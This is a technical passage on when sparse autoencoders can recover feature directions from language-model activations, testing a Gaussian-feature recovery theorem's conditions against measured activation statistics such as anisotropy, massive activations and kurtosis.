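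The mean activation vector isn't exactly zero, because the strengths are never negative and so can't cancel. But its length is only √(s/n) times that of a typical activation vector, or 0.7 per cent for s = 3 and 4 per cent for s = 100, so it is reasonable for Chen and colleagues to treat X as centred and fix the SAE's shared offset b₀ at zero.

Individual pairs of tokens vary much more around this average. With three features per token, about one pair in 7,300 shares a feature, and its cosine rises to about 1/3. With 100 features per token, about one pair in seven shares at least one, but a single shared feature adds only 0.01 to the cosine. That is too small to stand out from the chance overlap between unrelated tokens, which is typically 0.026.

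The cloud should also have nearly the same width in every direction. The covariance matrix of the activations records how much they vary along each direction, and its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's own principal axes. When all features are equally common and equally strong, the covariance matrix is almost exactly VᵀV/n. The sparsity s cancels, because features that occur more often are also weaker. For a Gaussian V, the eigenvalues of this matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, and lie between

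(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

This range is 0.72 to 1.33. The direction with the most variance therefore has less than twice as much as the direction with the least, and it accounts for under 0.1 per cent of the total variance.

The remaining spread arises because the principal axes are chosen for extreme variance and so depend on V. The top axes lie along directions in which many features happen to point. Along any direction fixed in advance, the variance is an average of 65,536 squared normal draws, and even the most unusual of the 1,536 coordinates has a variance within about 2 per cent of 1. With more features per dimension, the range across the principal axes would be narrower still.

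Checking this prediction requires many more tokens than dimensions. With 10,000 tokens, sampling error alone would make a cloud with exactly equal variance in all directions appear to have eigenvalues from about 0.37 to 1.94. With 100 million tokens, this error is under 1 per cent.

Each coordinate of x should also be nearly Gaussian across tokens, even if s is 1, because it is the sum of s entries from a single column of V, divided by √s, and those entries are themselves normal draws. A common check is the excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable with variance one, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) explain in *Independent Component Analysis*, typically positive for spiky distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat ones. With three features per token, the excess kurtosis of every coordinate should be within about 0.02 of zero.

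The reverse inference is much weaker, because coordinates can look Gaussian when V is not. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the unnormalised kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and that multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. If the entries of V have variance one and excess kurtosis κ, the coordinates of x therefore have an excess kurtosis of about κ/s, where s is the number of active features per token. For a matrix of random signs, κ = −2. With three features per token, the coordinates' excess kurtosis would be −0.67, which is easy to tell from a Gaussian's zero. With 100, a more realistic number, it would be −0.02, which is too close to zero to reveal the shape of the entries of V.

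Nearly all activation vectors should have about the same length. The squared length of x has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), the same as for a single feature, so lengths vary by about 1.8 per cent around 39.2. For s = 3, a third of the variance in squared length comes from the features' own lengths and the rest from chance overlaps between features in the same token. In 100 million tokens, about two vectors should be more than 10 per cent longer than average.

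### Gaussian features without Gaussian activations

The activations in this model are not Gaussian, even though they have the nearly constant lengths, nearly equal variances and bell-shaped coordinates that Gaussian activation vectors would have.

If we redrew V many times for one fixed token, its activation vector would have exactly a standard Gaussian distribution, because it is a sum of s independent Gaussian vectors divided by √s. The proof of the recovery theorem uses this randomness in V. But a trained model has only one V. With s = 3, that V gives one activation vector for each set of three features, so the activations across tokens take only finitely many values and can't have a Gaussian distribution.

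Most ways of looking at the data will not reveal the difference. Along any direction chosen independently of V, such as the starting weights of a latent, each token's projection is the sum of s independent normal draws. These projections follow a bell curve with variance 1, the same as for a single coordinate.

When the direction points along a true feature, tokens that lack the feature still form a bell curve with variance 1, produced by small overlaps with other features. Tokens that contain it are shifted upwards by the feature's length times its strength, which is √(d/s). With three features per token, the shift is 22.6 standard deviations and affects one token in 21,800. The histogram is therefore a bell curve with a tiny, distant bump, and any sensible threshold will separate the two.

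With 100 features per token, the bump contains one token in 655 but sits only 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so it overlaps the tail of the bell curve. A latent that points exactly along the feature and is active above 3 standard deviations would detect about 82 per cent of the tokens with the feature, but about half of the tokens that activate it would not contain the feature. Raising the threshold to 3.9 would make almost 95 per cent of its activations correct, but the latent would miss half of the feature's occurrences.

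The data's excess kurtosis is close to zero along a random direction, but along a true feature it is about 11 with three features per token and about 0.3 with 100. The non-Gaussian part of the data is therefore concentrated in a small number of directions, which are the ones an SAE has to find.

### Why exactly Gaussian activations would hide the features

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones, when nobody knows how they were mixed. It assumes that each observation is x = As, where the entries of s are independent sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. Apart from notation this is the model X = HV, with the coefficients as sources and the features as columns of A. (The s here is a vector of sources and has nothing to do with sparsity.)

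ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja give the argument for two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 and a mixing matrix A that only rotates them. The observations then form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud doesn't change it, so it contains no information about the directions of the columns of A. They compare this with two sources spread evenly over an interval. Mixing these produces a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of A, so the directions can be read from the picture.

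The same argument covers a feature matrix with more features than dimensions. Suppose the n coefficients were independent standard Gaussians. The activations would then be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance VᵀV. Now replace V by QV, where Q is any rotation of the n-dimensional space of coefficients. The covariance becomes

(QV)ᵀ(QV) = VᵀQᵀQV = VᵀV

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The new matrix contains entirely different features, each a mixture of the old ones, but it produces exactly the same distribution of activations. No amount of data could tell the two apart.

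This doesn't depend on the coefficients being Gaussian. If the activations were exactly Gaussian for any reason, their mean and covariance would describe them completely. In the running example, the mean and covariance contain about 1.2 million numbers, while V has 100 million entries. An SAE trained on such data would still produce a set of directions, since training can always reduce the loss, but nothing in the data would make one dictionary correct and another wrong.

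*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) notes that principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the axes along which data vary most, uses only variances and covariances. PCA can therefore remove correlations between components but not other kinds of dependence, and the directions it finds are always perpendicular. When there are more features than dimensions, the true features can't all be perpendicular, so PCA can't recover them all. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* credits Comon with proving that independent component analysis (ICA) determines the mixing matrix, except for the order and scale of its columns. The proof requires that at most one source be Gaussian.

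ICA finds the sources by looking for the least Gaussian projections. Hyvärinen and Oja base this on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than its parts, so a direction that mixes several sources usually looks more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source. In their basic setting there are as many observed signals as sources, and a suitable direction can cancel all but one source. An SAE can't do this when n exceeds d, so the bump along a true feature sits on a background of interference.

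The results also assume independent sources, and the rows of H violate this. When every token contains exactly three features, the presence of one makes each of the others about a third less likely. In real text the dependence is surely stronger, and often one feature makes another more likely. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a weaker condition than independence, in which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another, and finds that non-Gaussian sources are then no longer enough to guarantee a unique answer. For SAEs, non-Gaussian activations are therefore necessary but not sufficient for finding V.

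So the recovery theorem requires non-Gaussian activations, even though it assumes Gaussian features. Heavy-tailed projections in a real model meet this requirement.

### Which findings would count against a Gaussian V

Other departures from the predictions are evidence against the model, but most count only against its assumptions about the feature matrix V and the coefficient matrix H taken together. A different H can often produce the same departure while V stays Gaussian.

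| Prediction | Value in the running example | Change to H that would break it with V still Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine between two features | About 0.17 | None, because it depends only on V |
| Mean cosine between two tokens | 0.00005 (s = 3) or 0.0015 (s = 100) | A feature present in nearly every token |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | 0.72 to 1.33 | Some features much more common or stronger than others |
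| Excess kurtosis of each coordinate | Close to 0 | Total strength that varies between tokens |
| Variation in the length of activation vectors | About 2 per cent | Total strength that varies between tokens |

A large shared mean is the simplest case. If one feature were present at the same strength in every token and accounted for half of the squared strength, the average cosine between tokens would be about 0.5 instead of 0.00005, even with a Gaussian V. Subtracting the mean, which an SAE's offset b₀ can do, would remove this feature. It would only partly remove a feature that varies in strength.

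Unequal feature frequencies strongly affect the spectrum. If one feature occurs in 10 per cent of tokens, with the usual strength for s = 3, the variance along its direction is about 47, far above the predicted maximum of 1.33. Real concepts differ in frequency, so an uneven spectrum would be unsurprising whatever the distribution of V.

The kurtosis and length of the activation vectors depend on the rule that the squared strengths in each token sum to one. Suppose half of all tokens contained two features and the other half four, each still at strength 1/√3. The activation vectors would have lengths of about 32 and 45, and every coordinate would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.33, even though each half of the data would look Gaussian on its own. The more general version of the theorem also assumes this rule. Chen and colleagues scale every activation vector to the same length before training,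 so the lengths can't then be used as a test.

Outlier coordinates are much harder to explain through H. A Gaussian V has no preferred direction, so a large mean or a dominant axis of variation should point in a random direction and spread over all 1,536 coordinates. Even if a single feature dominated every token, its largest coordinate would typically be only about 3.5 times as large as an ordinary one. The largest of all 100 million entries in V would be about 5.8. With at most three features per token and squared strengths that sum to one, no activation coordinate could exceed √3 × 5.8, or about 10, regardless of the rest of H.

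With 100 features per token, the limit rises to about 32, but reaching it would require the 100 features with the largest entries in one coordinate to occur together. If a real model had a coordinate hundreds of times larger than the others at these levels of sparsity, either its feature matrix would not be Gaussian or its activations would contain a component that X = HV leaves out.

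## A recovery theorem for Gaussian features, in numbers

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about the model X = HV. The identifiability theorem gives conditions under which the data determine the features. The training theorem gives stricter conditions under which a simplified version of their algorithm recovers them. Only the training theorem assumes Gaussian features, meaning that the entries of V are independent standard Gaussians.

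The identifiability theorem appears in the June 2025 version. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps the conditions but leaves out the theorem and its proof.

### When the data determine the features

Both theorems apply to what Chen and colleagues call decomposable data. In such data, the squared strengths in each row of H sum to one, and all features have lengths of order √d. The features must also be incoherent, with the largest cosine between any two of them tending to zero as n grows. The coefficient matrix H has to meet three conditions:

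- H1, sparsity. No token contains more than s features, and s stays fixed as the number of features grows.
- H2, non-degeneracy. A feature's average strength, taken over the tokens that contain it, stays above some fixed positive number. This has to hold for every feature.
- H3, low co-occurrence. For any two features i and j, consider the share of tokens with feature i that also contain feature j. The largest such share, ρ₂, has to be far below 1/√n.

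These conditions describe what happens as n grows to infinity, so no single data set strictly meets or violates them, but the running example shows how demanding they are. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is 1/256, or about 0.4 per cent. If every set of s features is equally likely, ρ₂ is (s − 1)/(n − 1). With three features per token, ρ₂ is 0.003 per cent, which is 128 times smaller than 1/√n. With 100 features per token, it is 0.15 per cent, only 2.6 times smaller, even if no two concepts are related in meaning.

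H3 also limits how common a feature can be. If a feature occurs in 1 per cent of all tokens, independently of every other feature, it also occurs in 1 per cent of the tokens that contain any other given feature. This exceeds the 0.4 per cent limit in the running example, so even if all features were independent, none could occur in more than a small fraction of 1 per cent of tokens.

The identifiability theorem shows that decomposable data X have a factorisation (H, V) whose n feature directions can be approximately rebuilt from any other pair (H′, V′) that produces X and meets the same conditions, even if V′ has a different number of features. The features in V′ contain n separate groups, and a nonnegative weighted sum of each group points almost exactly along one feature in V. If V′ also has n features, each group has a single member, so the two feature matrices nearly agree, up to order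 and length. If V′ has more, it has split some features into parts.

The theorem assumes no probability distribution for either matrix and does not require knowing the number of features, n, in advance. Chen and colleagues note that earlier dictionary learning results fixed this number. The theorem does require the data to contain at least as many tokens as features.

The proof averages the activation vectors of all tokens that contain feature i. Feature i enters the average with its mean strength, which H2 bounds away from zero, while every other feature enters with a weight of at most ρ₂. In the running example with three features per token, averaging the tokens that contain feature i in a sample of 100 million would give a vector within about 1.3 degrees of the true feature. This proves that the answer is essentially unique but gives no way to compute it, because choosing the right tokens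 requires knowing H.

### What the training theorem adds

An SAE has only X, so each latent has to select its own tokens. In the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse, the M weight vectors start at random points on the unit sphere, and all latents have the same negative bias b. In each iteration, every latent computes a weighted sum over all N tokens and moves its weight vector towards it:

g = Σₗ r(w · xₗ) xₗ, and then w ← (w + ηg) / ‖w + ηg‖

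η is the learning rate, and the weight r(u) equals φ(u + b) + u·φ′(u + b), where φ is the nonlinearity. For an ordinary ReLU, r(u) would be zero on tokens that leave the latent inactive and 2u + b on tokens that activate it. So the update moves the latent towards a weighted average of the tokens that activate it. This resembles the average in the identifiability proof, except that the latent's activity selects the tokens. If one feature is over-represented among those tokens, the average leans towards that feature. The new weight vector then responds more strongly to tokens that contain the feature, and the next average leans further towards it.

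Proving that this process ends at the right place requires showing that the other 65,535 features don't pull the latent elsewhere. For this step, Chen and colleagues assume V is Gaussian, which lets them treat most of V as fresh random numbers even after several updates.

The training theorem keeps H1 to H3 and adds a two-part condition called feature balance. One part requires that the most common feature be at most some power of log n times as common as the rarest. The theorem does not specify the power. For n = 65,536, the natural logarithm is about 11, so the maximum factor would be about 11, 123 or 1,364 for powers of 1, 2 or 3. For comparison, the target frequencies in the practical algorithm span a factor of 1,000.

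The other part sets a minimum strength for each feature. The cut-off hᵢ is the largest value that feature i's strength reaches in at least a certain share of the tokens that contain it, where that share is one divided by a power of log n. The theorem requires hᵢ² to be far above log log n / log n, which is 0.22 in the running example. When all s features in a token are equally strong, hᵢ² is 1/s. This gives 0.33 for three features per token, which is barely above 0.22, and 0.01 for 100 features, which is far below it.

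The theorem also requires a learning rate of at least about 1/(pN), a target activation frequency p within a certain range and a sufficiently large number of latents. If these conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − n^(−4ε) over the random draw of V, every feature has its own latent, and the cosine similarity between the two tends to 1. This takes at most 1/ς iterations. The theorist can choose the small positive constants ε and ς, but a smaller ε lowers the guaranteed probability and a smaller ς raises the limit on iterations.

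Chen and colleagues call incoherence "a weaker and more natural assumption than Gaussianity" and suggest that the training analysis might extend to other incoherent features. They have not proved this, and they say that extending their probabilistic methods beyond Gaussian features is non-trivial.

### The algorithm in the proof and the algorithm in use

The theorem covers a stripped-down relative of the method that Chen and colleagues apply to language models, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA).

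| | Algorithm in the theorem | Group Bias Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Output scales | Tend to zero | Trained along with the weights |
| Shared offset b₀ | Fixed at zero | Trained along with the weights |
| Biases | One fixed negative value | Start at zero and change during training |
| Nonlinearity | Smooth approximation of the ReLU | JumpReLU on language models |
| Weight updates | All tokens at once, then rescaling to length one | Small batches and a standard optimiser |
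| Target frequency p | The same for all latents | Ten groups by default, from 10 to 0.01 per cent |

The vanishing output scale is the most drastic simplification. In an ordinary SAE, the gradient for each latent depends on x − f(x), the part of the activation vector that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. In the theorem, f(x) tends to zero with the output scales, so the SAE never reconstructs anything and each latent trains on the whole of x as if it were the only one. The proof can then follow one latent at a time, and the result extends easily to several groups with different target frequencies.

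The theorem keeps the bias fixed, so its "bias adaptation" involves no adaptation. Chen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a Gaussian V makes the pre-activations approximately normal, with mean b and variance 1. A fixed bias therefore gives a known activation frequency, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above −b. For example, a bias of −3.54 gives p = 0.0002.

A normal table can't give the frequency at which a latent is active on real activations, so GBA measures it on recent tokens every 50 training steps. If a latent was active more often than its target, GBA lowers its bias by 1 per cent of that latent's largest recent pre-activation. If it was active on fewer than one token in a million, GBA raises the bias by 1 per cent of the average of these maxima across the group. Between those two limits, GBA leaves the bias unchanged, so the target works more like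 a ceiling. The bias also can't fall below −1, which allows a few latents to exceed the ceiling when they match very common features.

The proof uses a smooth nonlinearity for mathematical convenience, and Chen and colleagues believe that a finer analysis would cover the ReLU, which has a corner. JumpReLU is further from the theory because it has a jump. It outputs zero below a threshold and the full inner product w · x above it, without subtracting the threshold. GBA works better with JumpReLU because lowering a bias then makes a latent more selective without weakening its output.

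The theorem and GBA also differ in scaling, since the theorem fixes the length of each row of H, while GBA can only fix the length of each activation vector. Chen and colleagues show that the two scalings are nearly equivalent if V is Gaussian, with a relative error in squared length of at most a constant times s√(log n / d). Without the constant, this bound is 0.25 in the running example with three features per token and 8.5 with 100. The bound is too loose to be useful with 100 features, although the lengths in a typical Gaussian model vary far less than it allows.

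### The permitted activation frequency

When each token contains exactly s features of equal strength, the training theorem requires

1/n ≲ p ≲ min{ n^(−(1 + 1/s)/2), n^(−2(1 + ε)²/s), d^(1 − ς)/n }

The sign ≲ means "at most, ignoring powers of log n". In the running example with s = 3, the lower limit is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. With ε close to zero, the first two upper limits are both n^(−2/3), or about 0.0006. The last upper limit, which involves the dimension, is 0.023 if ς is close to zero and about 0.0006 if ς is 1/2, which corresponds to two iterations.

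So p must lie between about 0.000015 and 0.0006. Each feature occurs in a fraction 0.000046 of tokens, which is within this range. A latent could therefore be active up to 13 times as often as its feature occurs and still satisfy the condition.

With 100 features per token, the upper limit rises to about 0.0037, and the feature frequency of 0.0015 is again inside the range. So the theorem is hard to apply to denser data for some reason other than the permitted frequencies.

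The dimension d restricts p only when d is small. With three features per token and ς close to zero, this means below about 40 dimensions. For large s, it means below about √n, which is 256 here. Chen and colleagues use √n as the boundary between light and heavy superposition, so the running example has light superposition even though it has 43 features per dimension. A model with 1,536 dimensions would need more than 2.4 million features to have heavy superposition.

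The upper limit on p, n^(−2(1 + ε)²/s), keeps the threshold so high that no unrelated feature can activate a latent on its own at the start of training. The fewer features a token contains, the stronger each one is, so the threshold has to be higher. For s = 1 or s = 2, the upper limit falls below the lower limit of 1/n and no frequency qualifies, so the theorem in this form applies only to tokens with at least three features. This gap comes from the method of proof, and there is no reason to think that training fails with one or two features per token.

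The ignored powers of log n matter a lot at this size. For s = 3, the largest permitted value is only 40 times the smallest, so the range would vanish if the true limits were each tighter by one factor of log n, which is 11 here.

The general version of the theorem gives an example of how large such factors can be. It states the condition in terms of the bias, which must lie between about −4.71 and −3.85 in the running example if we take the formula literally. For a standard normal distribution, these biases correspond to frequencies from 0.0000012 to 0.00006, roughly a tenth of the limits above. The two versions differ only by powers of log n, so they are equivalent for the theory's purposes. The numerical limits are therefore rough orders of magnitude, too imprecise for choosing p for an actual SAE.

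### The required number of latents

The condition on the width of the SAE is

M ≳ n · p^(−s/(1 − ε)²)

With ε close to zero, this is n·p^(−s). Some text copies of the ICLR paper omit the minus sign in the exponent, but the general theorem in the appendix confirms it. Without the minus sign, an SAE with less than one latent would satisfy the condition in the running example.

The requirement comes from the random initialization. Let z be the inner product between a latent's initial weight vector and a particular feature. When V is Gaussian, z is a standard normal draw. On a token that contains the feature, the feature contributes z/√s to the latent's pre-activation. The proof needs a latent for which this contribution alone exceeds the threshold −b, so z must exceed √s times the threshold.

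Ignoring powers of log n, a normal draw exceeds the threshold b with probability about e^(−b²/2), which is p, and exceeds √s·b with probability about e^(−sb²/2), which is p^s. On average, it therefore takes about p^(−s) latents to find one that starts close enough to a given feature. The proof reserves a separate group of latents for each of the n features, which gives the factor n.

| Case | p | Latents required | Latents used |
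|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, s = 3 | 0.0002 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| Running example, s = 3, largest permitted p | 0.0006 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| Running example, s = 100, largest permitted p | 0.0037 | 10²⁴⁸ | – |
| Simulation with n = 384, s = 3 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁸ | 1,024 |
| Simulation with n = 65,536, s = 3 | Varied | At least 3 × 10¹⁴ | 262,000 |

An SAE with 8 × 10¹⁵ latents would have more than 100 billion times as many latents as the SAEs that Chen and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and about 10¹⁹ weights. With 100 equally strong features per token, the SAE would need more latents than any possible computer could store. Without the factor n, the required number would still be about 10¹¹ for s = 3 and p = 0.0002.

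These figures also understate the theorem's requirements because they set ε to zero, which makes the guaranteed probability of success, 1 − n^(−4ε), zero as well. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is about 98.8 per cent, but the largest permitted p falls to 0.00013 and the smallest sufficient width rises to about 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

Unequal strengths can greatly reduce the required width. In the general theorem, the exponent s becomes 1/hᵢ², where hᵢ is the cut-off from the feature balance condition. Suppose tokens contain 100 features, but each feature has a strength of at least 1/2 in a reasonable share of its tokens. At most four features in a token can be that strong, because the squared strengths sum to one, so on average a feature could be that strong in at most 4 per cent of its tokens. That may be enough, since the theorem only requires a share of one divided by a power of log n.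 The exponent then falls from 100 to 4, and at p = 0.0002 the required width is about 4 × 10¹⁹. This width is still impossible in practice, but it shows that the figure of 10²⁴⁸ depends mainly on the assumption of equal strengths. More uneven strengths also tend to lower the largest permitted p, which offsets part of the gain.

The simulations recovered the features with far fewer latents than the theorem requires. With 384 features, the theorem requires about 375,000 times as many latents as the SAE had. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the theorem's vanishing output scale. In their simulations the output scale is 1, so once a latent matches a feature, the SAE's output contains that feature and x − f(x) no longer does. The feature then stops attracting other latents, which can still match the remaining features. The theorem does not account for this benefit because its latents train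 independently. Chen and colleagues leave the analysis of interacting latents open.

That explanation is plausible, but it concerns how latents avoid duplicating one another, while the width requirement comes from needing a latent that starts well aligned with the feature by chance. The proof also seems to require better initial alignment than training does. With p = 0.01 the threshold is 2.33, so for s = 3 the proof requires a latent whose initial inner product with the feature is at least 4.03. About one latent in 36,000 meets this requirement for a given feature. (The formula p^(−s) gives one in a million, and the difference is another of the ignored logarithmic factors.) Among 1,024 latents, the largest initial inner product is typically about 3.2.

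Such a latent falls short of the requirement, but the other two features in a token often make up the difference. At the start of training, it would be active on about 29 per cent of the tokens that contain its feature and on about 1 per cent of the rest. Its first update would therefore tend to move it towards the feature, although other features with similar inner products would compete. Chen and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient and don't rule out recovery when they aren't met.

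## How real transformer activations are distributed

If V were Gaussian and all features were equally common, the activation vectors of many tokens would form a round cloud centred on zero. Activations in trained language models differ from this in most respects. How much they differ varies between models and depends heavily on whether the sample includes the first token of each text.

### The shared mean

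The activation vectors of unrelated tokens usually point in similar directions. Ethayarajh reported this in 2019 for three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) cites that work as evidence that the cosine similarity between such vectors often exceeds 0.5. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

Later models can be more extreme. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters on 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages. For each model, they took the layer where its representations of the languages overlapped most and averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of activation vectors. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, while the Gaussian model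 predicts at most 0.0015 in the running example.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* models each activation vector as a fixed vector μ, shared by all tokens at that layer, plus noise that varies by token. The average cosine similarity between tokens' activations is then roughly the fraction of their squared length that comes from μ. At 0.99, the noise is only about a tenth as long as μ.

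Even a cosine this high is weak evidence against a Gaussian V, because a single feature present in every token could produce it. Holmström and colleagues cite Biś and colleagues (2021), who attributed much of the anisotropy to a shift that all the vectors share. They also cite researchers who trace it to self-attention or the Adam optimiser.

Some of the shift is already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the average cosine between these embeddings was 0.12 for T5-large, 0.30 for the uncased version of BERT-large and 0.32 for RoBERTa-large. All three models have 1,024 dimensions, where the cosines between independent Gaussian vectors would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.03.

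The vectors that single layers add to the residual stream look more random. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) recorded them in a Llama model for 4,096 tokens. The cosines between what one layer added for one token and what the next layer added for a different token averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Random directions would give a standard deviation of 0.016 in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and about 0.033 in 940 dimensions. These pairs come from neighbouring layers, so the result doesn't rule out a mean shared by everything a single layer adds. But it suggests that the shared mean may be smaller for an SAE trained on the output of one block than for an SAE trained on the residual stream itself.

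### Variance across directions

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, so it measures variation around the mean. Holmström and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 98 per cent of this variance at the same layers.

| Model | Mean cosine between random vectors | Components holding 98 per cent of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
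| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have 4,096-dimensional activations. At this width, a Gaussian V with 65,536 equally common features would need more than 3,900 components. OPT-6.7B comes fairly close to that number, but almost all the variance in Qwen3-8B lies in two dimensions.

The two models have the same average cosine, so average cosine is a poor guide to how evenly the variance is distributed. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes this point, citing Rudman and colleagues (2022), whose measure, IsoScore, doesn't change when every vector shifts by the same amount. None of the 21 models has a low average cosine, but OPT and XGLM show that a trained model can have widely distributed variance once the mean is subtracted.

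A model with two dominant components can still have many features. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of the input. In the layers with two dominant components, classifiers given only those components did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining directions were 96 to 99 per cent accurate. When they removed the top two components from sentence vectors at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the remaining cloud of vectors was much rounder. The features might therefore still resemble Gaussian vectors in the thousands of directions that account for the last 2 per cent of the variance.

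Common features alone can't produce a spectrum like that of Qwen3-8B if all features have equal strength. With three features per token, a single feature accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the total variance, which it reaches when it occurs in half of all tokens. The dominant directions would have to come from features much stronger than the rest, or from something that the model X = HV leaves out.

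Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, used a different measure, the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. Oskin trained small GPT-2-type models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Averaged over the five runs that trained successfully, the ratio was roughly 10 in the middle of the network and at least 70 at the last layer. A Gaussian V with 65,536 features would give about 760.

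### Massive activations

Some models have single coordinates that are far too large for a Gaussian V. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) repeats a 2024 definition by Sun and colleagues, under which a coordinate of an activation vector is a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median for that layer. In the running example, the largest coordinate of a vector is typically about 5 times the median, and with three features per token none could exceed about 15 times the median.

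Massive activations appear in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters, and their values barely change with the content. One of them can dominate a vector. Suppose that 1,535 coordinates in the running example are standard normal draws and the last is 1,000 times their median magnitude. The vector is then about 17 times as long as usual, and 99.7 per cent of its squared length comes from that last coordinate.

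The value is nearly constant across first tokens, so it adds almost no variance among them, but it can add a lot of variance to a sample that mixes first tokens with others. If each text had one such vector, first tokens would contribute about 13 per cent of the total squared length in texts of 2,048 tokens and about 91 per cent in sentences of 30 tokens.

This may explain why two components hold nearly all the variance in Qwen3-8B. The texts were single sentences, and the dominant components contained no information about language. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would test this conjecture. If it is right, the extreme spectrum comes from a small share of the tokens and reveals little about V.

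Small models have milder outliers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) trained standard transformers with 160 million and 290 million parameters, averaged the absolute value of each coordinate over tokens, and divided the largest average by the median. The ratio was 34 in the smaller model and 28 in the larger, compared with about 1.01 for a Gaussian V. In the larger model, the outlier coordinate was about as large at the first token as at other tokens. Subtracting the mean would remove much of this outlier if its value were steady across tokens, but would have little effect on an outlier that appears only at first tokens.

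McClendon and colleagues also found that the largest coordinate isn't always dominant. In one token's vector, setting it to zero changed the root mean square by only about 5 per cent, so it held roughly a tenth of the squared length. Several other coordinates of that token were also large.

### How massive activations arise in training

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters. The runs differed only in their seed. The three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed in detail, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text.

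Their explanation of why large values are useful starts with attention. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token, which every later token can see. During training, error signals from all those later tokens add up at the first token. Each block divides its input by the input's root mean square, which also divides the error signals by the same number. A very large vector at the first token therefore keeps them small.

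McClendon and colleagues tested this by setting individual large coordinates to zero and measuring the size of the error signal. That size multiplied by the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 throughout. The protection therefore depends on the vector's overall size, regardless of which coordinates contribute to it.

Weight decay, a routine part of training that continually shrinks a network's weights, limits the growth. When McClendon and colleagues continued a run from near its peak, the median activation size kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 per cent with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. Stronger weight decay also made the massive activation's peak earlier and lower, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the decay coefficient.

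The large values line up with coordinate axes, and none of this explains why. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and attributed the alignment to Adam, an optimiser that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, and the usual outliers did not appear. The alignment is a departure from a Gaussian V, which has no preferred axes, but it seems to depend on the optimiser rather than being inherent to language models.

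Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Vemula tested the idea that they arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the source of the final prediction. The test model had two streams, only one of which fed the prediction. That stream still had an outlier coordinate, with a ratio of 7 instead of 28, and the coordinate was now 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the stream raised the first-token figure to 4.7.

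Vemula concludes that massive activations probably have a function. However, another of Vemula's models, which normalised the vectors used to compute attention, reached a similar prediction error with a ratio of 6.8 and no concentration at the first token. So the function Vemula describes can't be essential, at least at this scale.

More important for the recovery theory, massive activations hardly depend on the text. They behave like a constant that the network adds at certain positions, and X = HV has no term for such a constant. So it is reasonable to treat them separately and ask whether the rest of the activation vector fits a Gaussian V.

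### Heavy tails

The largest measured departures from a Gaussian distribution are in excess kurtosis, which the Gaussian model predicts to be within about 0.02 of zero. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained models with 24 layers, 768 dimensions and 194 million parameters. In a standard model trained with AdamW, excess kurtosis was 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. Vemula measured 81 in the standard model with 160 million parameters.

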